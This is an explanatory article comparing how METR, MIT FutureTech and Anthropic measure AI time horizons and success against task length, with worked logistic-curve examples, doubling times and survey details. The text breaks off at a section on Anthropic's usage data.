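# Comparing AI capability measurements across studies that use different task sets

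## How success is measured against task length

Studies of artificial intelligence (AI) have usually tested a system on a collection of tasks, called a task set, and reported the share it completes. In a newer approach, researchers also record human time, which is how long a competent person needs for each task without AI. They then fit a success-duration curve, which shows how the system's chance of success varies with human time. The best-known summary of this curve is the 50% horizon, the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

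Published 50% horizons for the same model can differ widely. The research organisation METR estimated about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model from the developer Anthropic. Using records of customer use, Anthropic (2026) found about 3.5 hours for requests sent through its programming interface, which mostly businesses use, and around 19 hours for conversations on its chat site, Claude.ai. Researchers also disagree about how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds a steep decline, while MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds a gentle one. Judging between such results requires knowing something about how the curves are produced.

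### Human time as a yardstick

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's founding paper on the subject, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take people, because benchmark scores are hard to compare. Each benchmark has its own mix of easy and hard questions, so 60% on one can't be compared directly with 30% on another. Benchmarks also quickly stop separating the best systems, as their scores approach 100%. Human time covers a far wider range. In METR's task set, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues placed GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds on this scale and o3 (2025) at 110 minutes.

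The mathematics comes from item response theory, a family of methods for analysing human examinations. Examiners usually infer each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead measured difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans take on a task. This lets them compute each model's horizon without using other models' results, and express it in minutes or hours rather than points on an abstract ability scale.

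*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT FutureTech study (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), offers one possible explanation for why longer tasks might be harder for AI systems. A task may contain a chain of critical steps, each dependent on the one before, so that a single fatal error spoils the result. If longer tasks contain longer chains, a system that can usually get through only so many steps will fail more often on them. This explanation relies on the steps being dependent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide the work.

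The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks. METR reports that among the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on roughly a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success at a given length is therefore partly an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. AI systems are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for 2 hours.

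### From a task set to a curve

Researchers first choose tasks and assign each a human completion time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They used more than 800 human baselines (timed attempts by skilled people), totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is. For 21 tasks, they used researchers' estimates instead.

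They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, inside a harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and memory and limits its attempts or spending. A program scored the attempts. Where a task allowed partial credit, the researchers set a threshold meant to represent human performance and counted anything below it as failure. They fitted a curve relating these passes and failures to the time each task took humans.

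Other groups follow the same steps with different tasks and measurements. Mertens and colleagues built 12,078 short work scenarios from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Workers with experience in the occupation reported how long each scenario would take and rated the AI answers from 1 to 9. The study's main test of success is a rating of at least 7, "useful as is". Anthropic had Claude estimate the human time and judge success from transcripts of real use. "Human time" and "success" therefore refer to different measurements in the three bodies of work, even where the graphs' axes have the same labels.

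### The logistic model

METR and MIT FutureTech both fit what statisticians call a logistic model:

log-odds of success = a + b × log10(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a 50% chance of success, the ratio is 1 and the log-odds are 0. An 80% chance means four successes for every failure, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. A 20% chance gives −1.386. Every log-odds value corresponds to a chance between 0% and 100%, so a straight line drawn through log-odds keeps predictions within that range, whereas one drawn through percentages would eventually leave it.

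The formula uses the base-10 logarithm of human time, so going from 1 minute to 10 counts as the same distance as going from 10 minutes to 100. If time is measured in minutes, *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. The slope, *b*, is the change in log-odds when human time grows tenfold. It is negative when longer tasks are harder, and a more negative slope means a steeper curve.

The chain of critical steps leads to this same equation under certain assumptions. Mertens and colleagues assume that the number of steps grows as human time raised to a power γ, and that the logarithm of the number of steps a system completes before failing follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution across attempts, with spread σ. The slope then equals −γ/σ. It is steep where longer tasks add many more dependent steps, and flat where they add few or where much of the variation in success has other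 causes. Mertens and colleagues' estimates do not depend on this interpretation. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

In an invented example, a model has *a* = 4 and *b* = −2, with time measured in minutes. For a 10-minute task, the logarithm of human time is 1, so the log-odds are 4 − 2 = 2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. For a 1,000-minute task, nearly 17 hours, the log-odds are 4 − 6 = −2 and the chance is 12%. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero. Here the logarithm is 2 at that point, so the horizon is 100 minutes.

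The 80% horizon lies where the log-odds equal 1.386. Solving 4 − 2x = 1.386 gives x = 1.307, or about 20 minutes. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to the results of Kwa and colleagues, who found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. In this model, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope. The 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent measurement, as METR (2026) cautions in a note on the limitations of its method. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so better results on hard tasks can flatten it enough to lower the 80% horizon.

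Doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the horizon at a fixed success rate to double. Suppose a model released a year later has the same slope but log-odds 1.2 higher at every length, so that *a* is 5.2. Its 50% horizon is the task length whose logarithm is 5.2/2 = 2.6, or 398 minutes. The horizon has grown almost fourfold in a year, or about two doublings, so the doubling time is about six months.

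### A steep curve and a flat curve with the same horizon

Another invented model has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.3. Its log-odds also reach zero at 100 minutes, so it would tie with the steep model in a ranking by 50% horizon. The table gives each model's chance of success and that of a successor whose log-odds are 1.2 higher at every task length.

| Human time | Steep curve | Steep, a year later | Flat curve | Flat, a year later |
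|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% | 65% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 96% | 57% | 82% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 77% | 50% | 77% |
| 1,000 minutes | 12% | 31% | 43% | 71% |
| 10,000 minutes | 2% | 6% | 35% | 65% |

An employer could give the steep model one-minute jobs with little checking, but would waste effort by giving it a 10,000-minute job, which is about a month of working hours. The flat model fails a third of the one-minute jobs but completes a third of the month-long ones. Its calculated 80% horizon is about a seventh of a second. No task set contains tasks that short, so the figure means only that the model doesn't reach 80% at any task length tested.

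The two curves also differ in how the year's gain is spread across task lengths. On the steep curve, success rises by 27 percentage points at 100 minutes but by only one point at 1 minute and four at 10,000 minutes. On the flat curve, it rises by between 21 and 29 points at every length in the table. Mertens and colleagues call progress concentrated in a narrow band of tasks a crashing wave, and progress that raises success on most tasks at once a rising tide.

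### Level, shape and pace

Much confusion in this field comes from conflating the level, shape and pace of success. Level is how often a system succeeds on tasks of a given length. Shape, which the slope describes, is how success changes as tasks get longer. Pace is how fast success improves from one generation of models to the next. Two studies can agree on any one of these and differ on the others.

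The three horizons of Claude Sonnet 4.5 express differences in success rate as human time. A given difference in success rate changes the horizon more when the curve is flatter. If a more lenient scorer adds 0.2 to the log-odds of success, which is five percentage points around the middle of the curve, the horizon rises from 100 minutes to 126 for the hypothetical model with the steep curve and from 100 to 464 for the one with the flat curve. If Anthropic's curves are flat, horizons of 3.5 and 19 hours may reflect a fairly modest gap in success rates.

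Within a single study, time horizons measured at different success rates can differ greatly in length but grow at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025 and the 80% horizon every 204 days, although the 50% horizon was four to six times as long. They are also more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon, because an easy task set raises the horizons of all models together and barely changes the trend. The doubling time matters more for forecasts. In their example, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, and if horizons double every 218 days, they reach one working month in about 4.8 years. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

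On shape the two research groups are far apart. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −0.27 on their own tasks and −1.08 when they refit METR's data. (The curve of an individual model can be steeper than either: a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a slope near −2.)

Pace is harder to compare, because the doubling time itself depends on the slope. With a constant slope, as in the examples above, it follows from a short formula:

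doubling time in years = 0.301 × |b| ÷ (yearly gain in log-odds)

where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2 and |b| is the slope without its minus sign. The two invented models improve by the same 1.2 a year, yet the horizon doubles every six months on the steep curve and every 27 days on the flat one. Real estimates behave in the same way. For the leading models of each period, Mertens and colleagues find a slope of −0.308 and a yearly gain of 0.411, and the formula returns their published doubling time of 2.7 months. Put the slope of −1.08 in its place, keep the same yearly gain, and the doubling time becomes nine and a half months. A doubling time of 2.7 months beside METR's seven is therefore weak evidence that AI improves faster on office tasks than on software tasks. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the dependence and prefer to state pace as the change in success at a fixed length,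 which on their tasks is a gain of 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

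## The case that success falls steeply with task length

METR argues that the time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether an AI system will complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its first study, reports that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time at tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about 4 hours. METR's explanation is that AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) often have the skill for each step but have more trouble stringing the steps together.

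### The 2025 study

Kwa and colleagues combined 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, a collection of software tasks built at METR, supplied 97, with human times from 1 minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, supplied seven, all with a human time of 8 hours. The remaining 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps in a developer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. The team wrote them to measure models released before 2023, which could do very little of the longer work.

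Professionals with about five years' experience on average succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. On each HCAST task, people and AI agents had to reach the same target score. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score that people achieved in 7 to 9 hours. Many tasks are variations on one another, so Kwa and colleagues divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which makes a family of nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

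Each model has its own fitted logistic curve, so both the horizon and the slope can differ between models. The method does not require the slope to be steep.

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success across tasks. Different models also tended to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, as one would expect if the tasks shared a common scale of difficulty. Human time predicts success least well at about one minute, where success drops abruptly between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. SWAA tasks are single steps, whereas HCAST tasks can require a series of actions, so part of the overall fall in success may come from this change in the kind of task.

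Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts, 31 by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32 by its later model o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its attempts, and o1 did so in only two. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, although o1's failures came from harder tasks. An agent that notices an error and tries something else can complete a longer chain of steps, so the drop in repeated actions is consistent with METR's explanation of why horizons grow. The sample is too small to show how much of the growth this drop explains.

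For their main result, Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each leading model's horizon on its release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. When they dropped the SWAA tasks and used only models from 2023 onwards, the trend agreed with the one since 2019. Horizons also grew exponentially on a public set of software problems, with a shorter doubling time. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

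### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models were completing most of the long tasks in the set. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15, and updated the description, the human time or both for another 53. The tasks it removed or changed were mostly confusing, wrongly scored or easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only five of them have human times from timed attempts.

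METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but older models tended to get lower horizons and newer models higher ones, which makes progress look faster. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 minutes to 320.

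| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and carried over their old horizons. The 196-day figure differs from the 2025 study's 207 days because it includes later models. METR also moved its tests to different software during the revision, but attributes only a small share of the changes to that. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. METR is an experienced team and followed the same general principles in both versions, yet improving its task set was enough to change the recent doubling time by about a fifth.

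Both versions show shorter doubling times in more recent periods. The evidence for this acceleration is weaker than that for the long-run trend because it comes from fewer models and depends more on the long tasks, most of which have estimated human times.

### Horizons in 2026

The essay *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes how quickly the next models exceeded expectations. Early in 2026, its author expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, while the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then measured at about 12 hours. The uncertainty had also grown, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for this model.

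In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its results. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting a curve to find the task length at which success and failure are equally likely requires examples of both. When a model completes nearly all the long tasks available, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures, and the true value could be much higher.

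In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the alarm over this result excessive, arguing that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3 hours, and many of METR's tasks are longer than that. Marcus is right that the 50% figure makes models look more reliable than they are. His objection does less to undermine the trend, since the 80% horizon had been growing at almost the same rate.

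METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did poorly on work that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's earlier curves describe work that a program can check, and a model's horizon on such work may overstate what it can do where success is harder to define.

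### From a steep curve to a crashing wave

Mertens and colleagues, not METR, coined the phrase "crashing waves" for the kind of progress they see in METR's results. When success falls steeply with task length, only tasks near a model's horizon have very uncertain outcomes. As the horizon grows, this uncertain band moves to tasks that take humans longer, and models go from nearly always failing the tasks it passes over to nearly always completing them.

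The table calculates this for four models using the logistic equation, assuming a slope of −2 throughout. That is roughly the slope implied by the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the 2025 study. The percentages are therefore derived from the horizons, and the last row is especially uncertain.

| Model and 50% horizon | 1-minute task | 10-minute task | 2-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
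| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | 75% | 29% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1 hour) | 97% | 83% | 35% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5 hours 20 minutes) | 99% | 95% | 70% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 (about 16 hours) | over 99% | 98% | 86% | 31% |

Between February and November 2025, the chance of success on a 2-hour task rose from 35% to 70%. Success on 1-minute tasks had almost no room to rise, and success on 40-hour tasks rose by 11 percentage points. The change would have looked much more abrupt to someone whose work consists of 2-hour software tasks than to someone with week-long projects.

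How quickly success rises on tasks of a given length depends on both the slope and the doubling time. Moving from a 10% to a 90% chance of success means raising the log-odds by 4.4. With a slope of −2, the horizon must grow about 157-fold, or 7.3 doublings. That takes a little over four years if horizons double every seven months, and less than two years if they double every 89 days. With the flatter slope of −1.08, which Mertens and colleagues obtained by refitting METR's data, it takes 13.5 doublings, or more than three years even at the faster pace. So on METR's own numbers, the transition spans a fairly wide range of horizons, and it happens fast mainly because horizons have been doubling so quickly. Success on individual tasks may change more suddenly than the curve does, since GPT-5's results were all-or-nothing on most tasks near its horizon.

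The curve may also be steeper at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's case for a steep fall still largely holds for longer tasks, which matter most for current models. But the finding also means that models would have become able to do tasks of a few minutes to half an hour nearly all at once, and that growth in the horizon across that range overstates how much they improved.

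### What Kwa still defends

In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 study, stands by its long-run trend on software and research tasks, in which horizons double every six to seven months. He also stands by the extrapolation that AI systems will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around 2030. He regards these as the most important numbers in the study.

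He argues that the trend covers such a wide range that errors in single measurements matter little. Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. If one of those two horizons were wrong by a factor of two, the number of doublings between them would change by one, and the doubling time by less than a tenth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, reached a similar result. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less stable. Errors that grow with task length are more worrying for the recent acceleration. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longest tasks have no timed attempts, so a consistent error in their estimated times could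 distort the trend in 2025.

The extrapolation already looks cautious. A model at 16 hours would reach 167 hours after about 3.4 more doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would happen in spring 2028 with a doubling every seven months, or in early 2027 with one every 89 days. Both dates assume that the 16-hour figure is roughly right and that growth continues on tasks so long that METR has barely been able to test them.

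Kwa considers the horizon of any single model uncertain. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he wrote in the METR note that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. He also accepts that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields, and that on some task sets success may not fall with task length at all. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a reasonable proxy for hours of work, and Kwa says he does not know why there was no correlation.

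Kwa rejects the idea that people can delegate any task shorter than a model's 50% horizon to that model. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are harmful or hard to detect. With a slope of −2, a model with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would reach 98% only on tasks of less than 4 minutes. Even that figure depends on a part of the curve that METR's tasks can't test properly. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

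## The case that success falls gently and rises across all tasks

METR's tasks are mostly technical, while Mertens and colleagues studied written tasks from ordinary jobs, such as restaurant bills and staff training. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, and newer models did better at every length. They conclude that AI is getting better at this work quickly and across a broad range of tasks, but without sudden jumps.

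### How the survey worked

O*NET lists 18,786 tasks across the US economy. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to estimate how much time a text-only language model would save an average worker on each, and kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) with an estimated saving of at least 10%. An earlier study of occupations' exposure to AI used a threshold of 50%. The 10% threshold includes many tasks that are only partly textual, but the results still describe only work that an AI model rated as suitable for AI.

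An O*NET entry is usually a single general sentence, such as "Create project status presentations for delivery to customers or project personnel." GPT-5 turned each entry into six specific scenarios, called instances, of about 150 words each. It then checked that each instance covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only text as output and contained all the necessary information. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid instances in ten rounds, which left 11,536 tasks.

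In one instance, with a human time of 5 minutes, a restaurant's payment system has just gone down, and the task is to prepare three separate bills from a table's orders, a happy-hour discount and two tax rates. In another, with a human time of a week, a training specialist at a manufacturer has $150,000 to design a nine-month programme for future supervisors.

The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, ranging from small open models to GPT-5. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for a single answer of no more than 700 words.

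Between September 2025 and July 2026, the researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a platform for paid online surveys. Raters had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater chose a task and checked that the instance was clear, realistic and representative. If it wasn't, the rater received a different one. The rater then scored five models' answers by how a manager would see them. The researchers did not tell raters that AI had written the answers.

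An answer scores 1 to 3 if it is not useful and 4 to 6 if it is useful after editing. It scores 7 if it meets the minimum requirements without editing, 8 if it matches an average worker's answer, and 9 if it is better than an average worker's answer. One rater marked down a set of restaurant bills for factual errors. The model had charged two customers $6 each for half a plate of calamari, which should have cost $3 after the discount.

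Mertens and colleagues excluded about 43% of their initial data and collected replacements. They removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly identical scores throughout, reported implausible times, rushed, or contradicted themselves. The final data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

The researchers discarded so much data that the reliability of the rest is in question, and careless ratings would hide a real fall in success. The attention checks give some evidence that the remaining ratings are reliable, since the slope was −0.267 for raters who passed all four checks and −0.272 for those who failed one. The researchers could confirm work histories for only some participants, but found no meaningful differences between those participants' answers and everyone else's.

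### A shallow curve

Across all models and instances, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

With a slope of −0.27, a tenfold increase in human time lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from the 60% average. The table shows the success rates from the three fitted curves at different task lengths.

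| Human time | Usable as delivered (7 or higher) | At least average-worker quality (8 or higher) | Better than an average worker (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

Success at the lowest standard falls by only 17 percentage points between tasks that take 5 minutes and tasks that take a working week, which is 480 times as long. Stricter standards lower the whole curve but leave its shape much the same.

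The estimate is precise, with a standard error of 0.017, so there is little doubt that success in this survey falls with task length. But an employer could predict little about any particular answer from length, because the model's pseudo-R², which measures how much better it fits than a constant success rate would, is only 0.005. Controlling for the raters' characteristics, the AI model and the occupation flattens the slope further, to −0.17.

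### Newer models and larger models

Mertens and colleagues tested 41 models and compared them separately by release date (2025 against 2023 and 2024) and by size (above and below 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

Newer models did better by a similar amount at every task length. The slope was within 0.01 of −0.27 for both groups. On the fitted curves, the 2025 models led by 8 percentage points at 5 minutes and by 9 at 40 hours.

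Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks. Their slope was −0.32, compared with −0.23 for smaller models, and their lead shrank from 10 percentage points on 5-minute tasks to 6 on 40-hour tasks. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for size and release date together, so it is not only because many of the larger models are newer.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks are harder to improve on than short ones and may require extra training in how to combine the parts. That would fit the results, since a newer model can benefit from better training as well as greater size. The comparison by size is less secure than the one between older and newer models, because developers of leading commercial models often don't disclose parameter counts and the researchers had to rely on estimates to sort some of them.

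For a worker, the comparison over time matters more. The whole curve has moved up almost in parallel, which means newer models have improved on both short and long tasks. The curve would be flattening if they had gained mainly on long tasks, and getting steeper if they had gained mainly on short ones.

### Why they expect gradual change

Hardly any task in the MIT data is close to certain failure or certain success, whereas a steep curve would put most tasks near one or the other. In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models had an estimated success rate of 67% on tasks of about 6 minutes and 44% on tasks of about 5 days. All but the shortest and longest 1% of instances fall between those lengths.

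In the fitted model, a task whose current chance of success is *p* gains about 0.411 × *p* × (1 − *p*) a year. The gain is largest when *p* is 50% and changes little on either side. It is 9 percentage points a year for the 6-minute tasks and 10 for the 5-day tasks. Everyone whose work resembles the tasks in the survey would therefore see similar progress at the same time. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray quotes Mertens comparing this to standing on a beach and seeing "the water rising around everyone, step by step".

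The flat slope explains why progress is broad, but it does not by itself make progress gradual. With log-odds rising by 0.411 a year, success takes about 4.4 years to rise from 60% to 90% and nearly 11 to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with the two to four years that METR's figures imply. If success on office tasks rose at METR's pace, a flat slope would mean abrupt change for nearly everyone at once. The prediction that workers will have time to adapt therefore depends on the measured pace as well as the slope.

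Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments and employers have several years to prepare, because AI is unlikely to go from poor to better than human on a group of tasks within a year. They add that workers may gain little protection by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does less well, since its success on those is rising too.

### Why they still call the pace fast

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%. Across tasks from 5 minutes to 24 hours, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, a manager who now sends back four answers in ten would send back two in ten within three years if the work stayed the same.

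Only one of the measures used by Mertens and colleagues supports their claim that progress is even faster at higher standards of quality. The doubling time is shorter at those standards than the 2.7 months they find at the minimum standard. But failure rates take longer to halve, at 2.3 to 3.1 years for average-worker quality and 3.2 to 4.5 years for superior quality. They consider doubling times less informative, so the measure they prefer suggests slower progress at higher standards.

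High reliability was also still rare at the end of the period, when the fitted curve for leading models reached 80% success only on tasks up to about 5 minutes long.

### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues extend the same equation to 2030, when it gives success rates on most tasks in the survey of 88% to 97% at the minimum standard, 85% to 96% at average-worker quality, and 78% to 91% at superior quality. Extending it further, they suggest that models could reach near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035.

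The projection depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that the log-odds of success keep rising by the same amount each year. The observed trend covers only six quarters, and the researchers give several reasons it might slow, including the rising cost of computing power, signs of slower progress in algorithms and physical limits on hardware. They therefore describe the projection as an upper bound, although they also call it their best estimate.

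They also assume that the slope stays constant. When they let it vary, they found a change of 0.027 a year with a standard error of 0.031, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over five years, though, that margin of error is wide enough for the curve to become flat or about 50% steeper. If it became steeper, success on long tasks would fall further behind success on short ones.

The third assumption concerns the curve's shape close to 100%, about which the survey provides little evidence. Mertens and colleagues got similar projections with an alternative, the complementary log-log curve, which approaches its upper and lower limits at different rates. But they fitted both curves to data in which the great majority of tasks had success rates far below 90%, so neither curve can show whether the last few failures are unusually hard to eliminate.

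The newest models in the survey, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so it doesn't include the later models with the longest horizons in METR's data. The equation predicts about 79% success on 1.5-hour tasks for leading models released in August 2026. Repeating the survey with those models would directly test the trend.

### What changed between March and July

Mertens and colleagues released preliminary results in March 2026 and a revision dated 21 July. The revision has more than three times as many ratings and supports the same conclusion.

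| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Share of data excluded | 34.6% | 43.0% |
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Slope | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Yearly rise in success | 8 to 11 points | 7.9 to 10 points |
| Time for failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Projected success | 80% to 95% by 2029 | 88% to 97% by 2030 |

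The headline results of the March and July versions look different, but the underlying equations hardly differ. The March summary reports a rise in success rate from about 50% to 65% on tasks of 3 to 4 hours, and the July summary reports a rise from 60% to over 70% on tasks of 1.5 hours. For a 3.5-hour task, the March equation gives about 56% in mid-2024 and 67% in the third quarter of 2025, and the July equation gives 57% and 69%. The March equation's starting value is therefore higher than the 50% in the March summary.

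Most of the increase in the projection comes from moving the target date. At the start of 2029, the July equation gives roughly 85% to 93% for tasks between 6 minutes and 5 days, within the range published in March. The doubling time fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, mainly because the fitted curve became flatter.

The flatter slope seems to reflect a change in the mix of data. Raters saw the five models' answers in a fixed order until 4 February 2026, and in random order after that. The earlier ratings have a steeper slope than the later ones (−0.36 against −0.24 in the July version), and their share of the data fell from three-quarters in March to a fifth in July. Within each group, the estimated slope became slightly steeper between versions. Correcting for the position of each answer barely changes the overall slope, so the two groups may differ for other reasons, such as which occupations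 took part. Both slopes are much flatter than the −1.08 for METR's data.

The March version also warned that people in some occupations are harder to survey and that their work may be harder to automate, which would make overall success look too high. The July version's larger sample, which covers 57.6% of the tasks eligible for the survey, reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### What the survey leaves out

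Every instance is self-contained, so the models did not have to open files, find missing information, use other software or talk to a client over several days. Real jobs often involve such work, and longer projects probably involve more of it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Raters judged the scenarios realistic, but that only partly addresses the problem, because a realistic scenario can still omit the part of the job that takes the most time.

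The 700-word limit may make long tasks easier, which would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues argue that a cap should instead hurt long tasks most and make the curve steeper, so it cannot explain why the curve is flat. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words. The week-long instance about future supervisors, for example, asks the model to describe a programme and how to evaluate it. Raters scored a brief plan, which has fewer parts that could be wrong than a full curriculum with schedules, assessments and materials. If the human time refers to the full job, the survey would understate how much harder long tasks are. Mertens and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and METR's mainly to a difference in the kind of task.

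The results also measure capability, and adoption can lag far behind it. The survey's prompts gave models everything they needed. An employer would have to gather that information, connect it to the model and comply with any rules on its use, which a small firm might not be able to afford. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, whatever a demonstration shows. Thompson directs FutureTech and co-wrote the study.

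Even widespread use would not directly cause job losses. Most jobs combine written tasks with physical or interpersonal ones, so Mertens and colleagues expect many employers to divide the work differently between people and AI. Wages could rise or fall, depending on whether AI takes over the tasks that require the most expertise or the routine ones.

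## The case for measuring the tasks people bring to AI

METR and MIT FutureTech both gave AI models tasks that researchers had prepared. Anthropic studied work that people had already brought to Claude. Its results show how often Claude succeeds in everyday use, where people choose the tasks, supply the context and can ask for corrections.

### A week of Claude use

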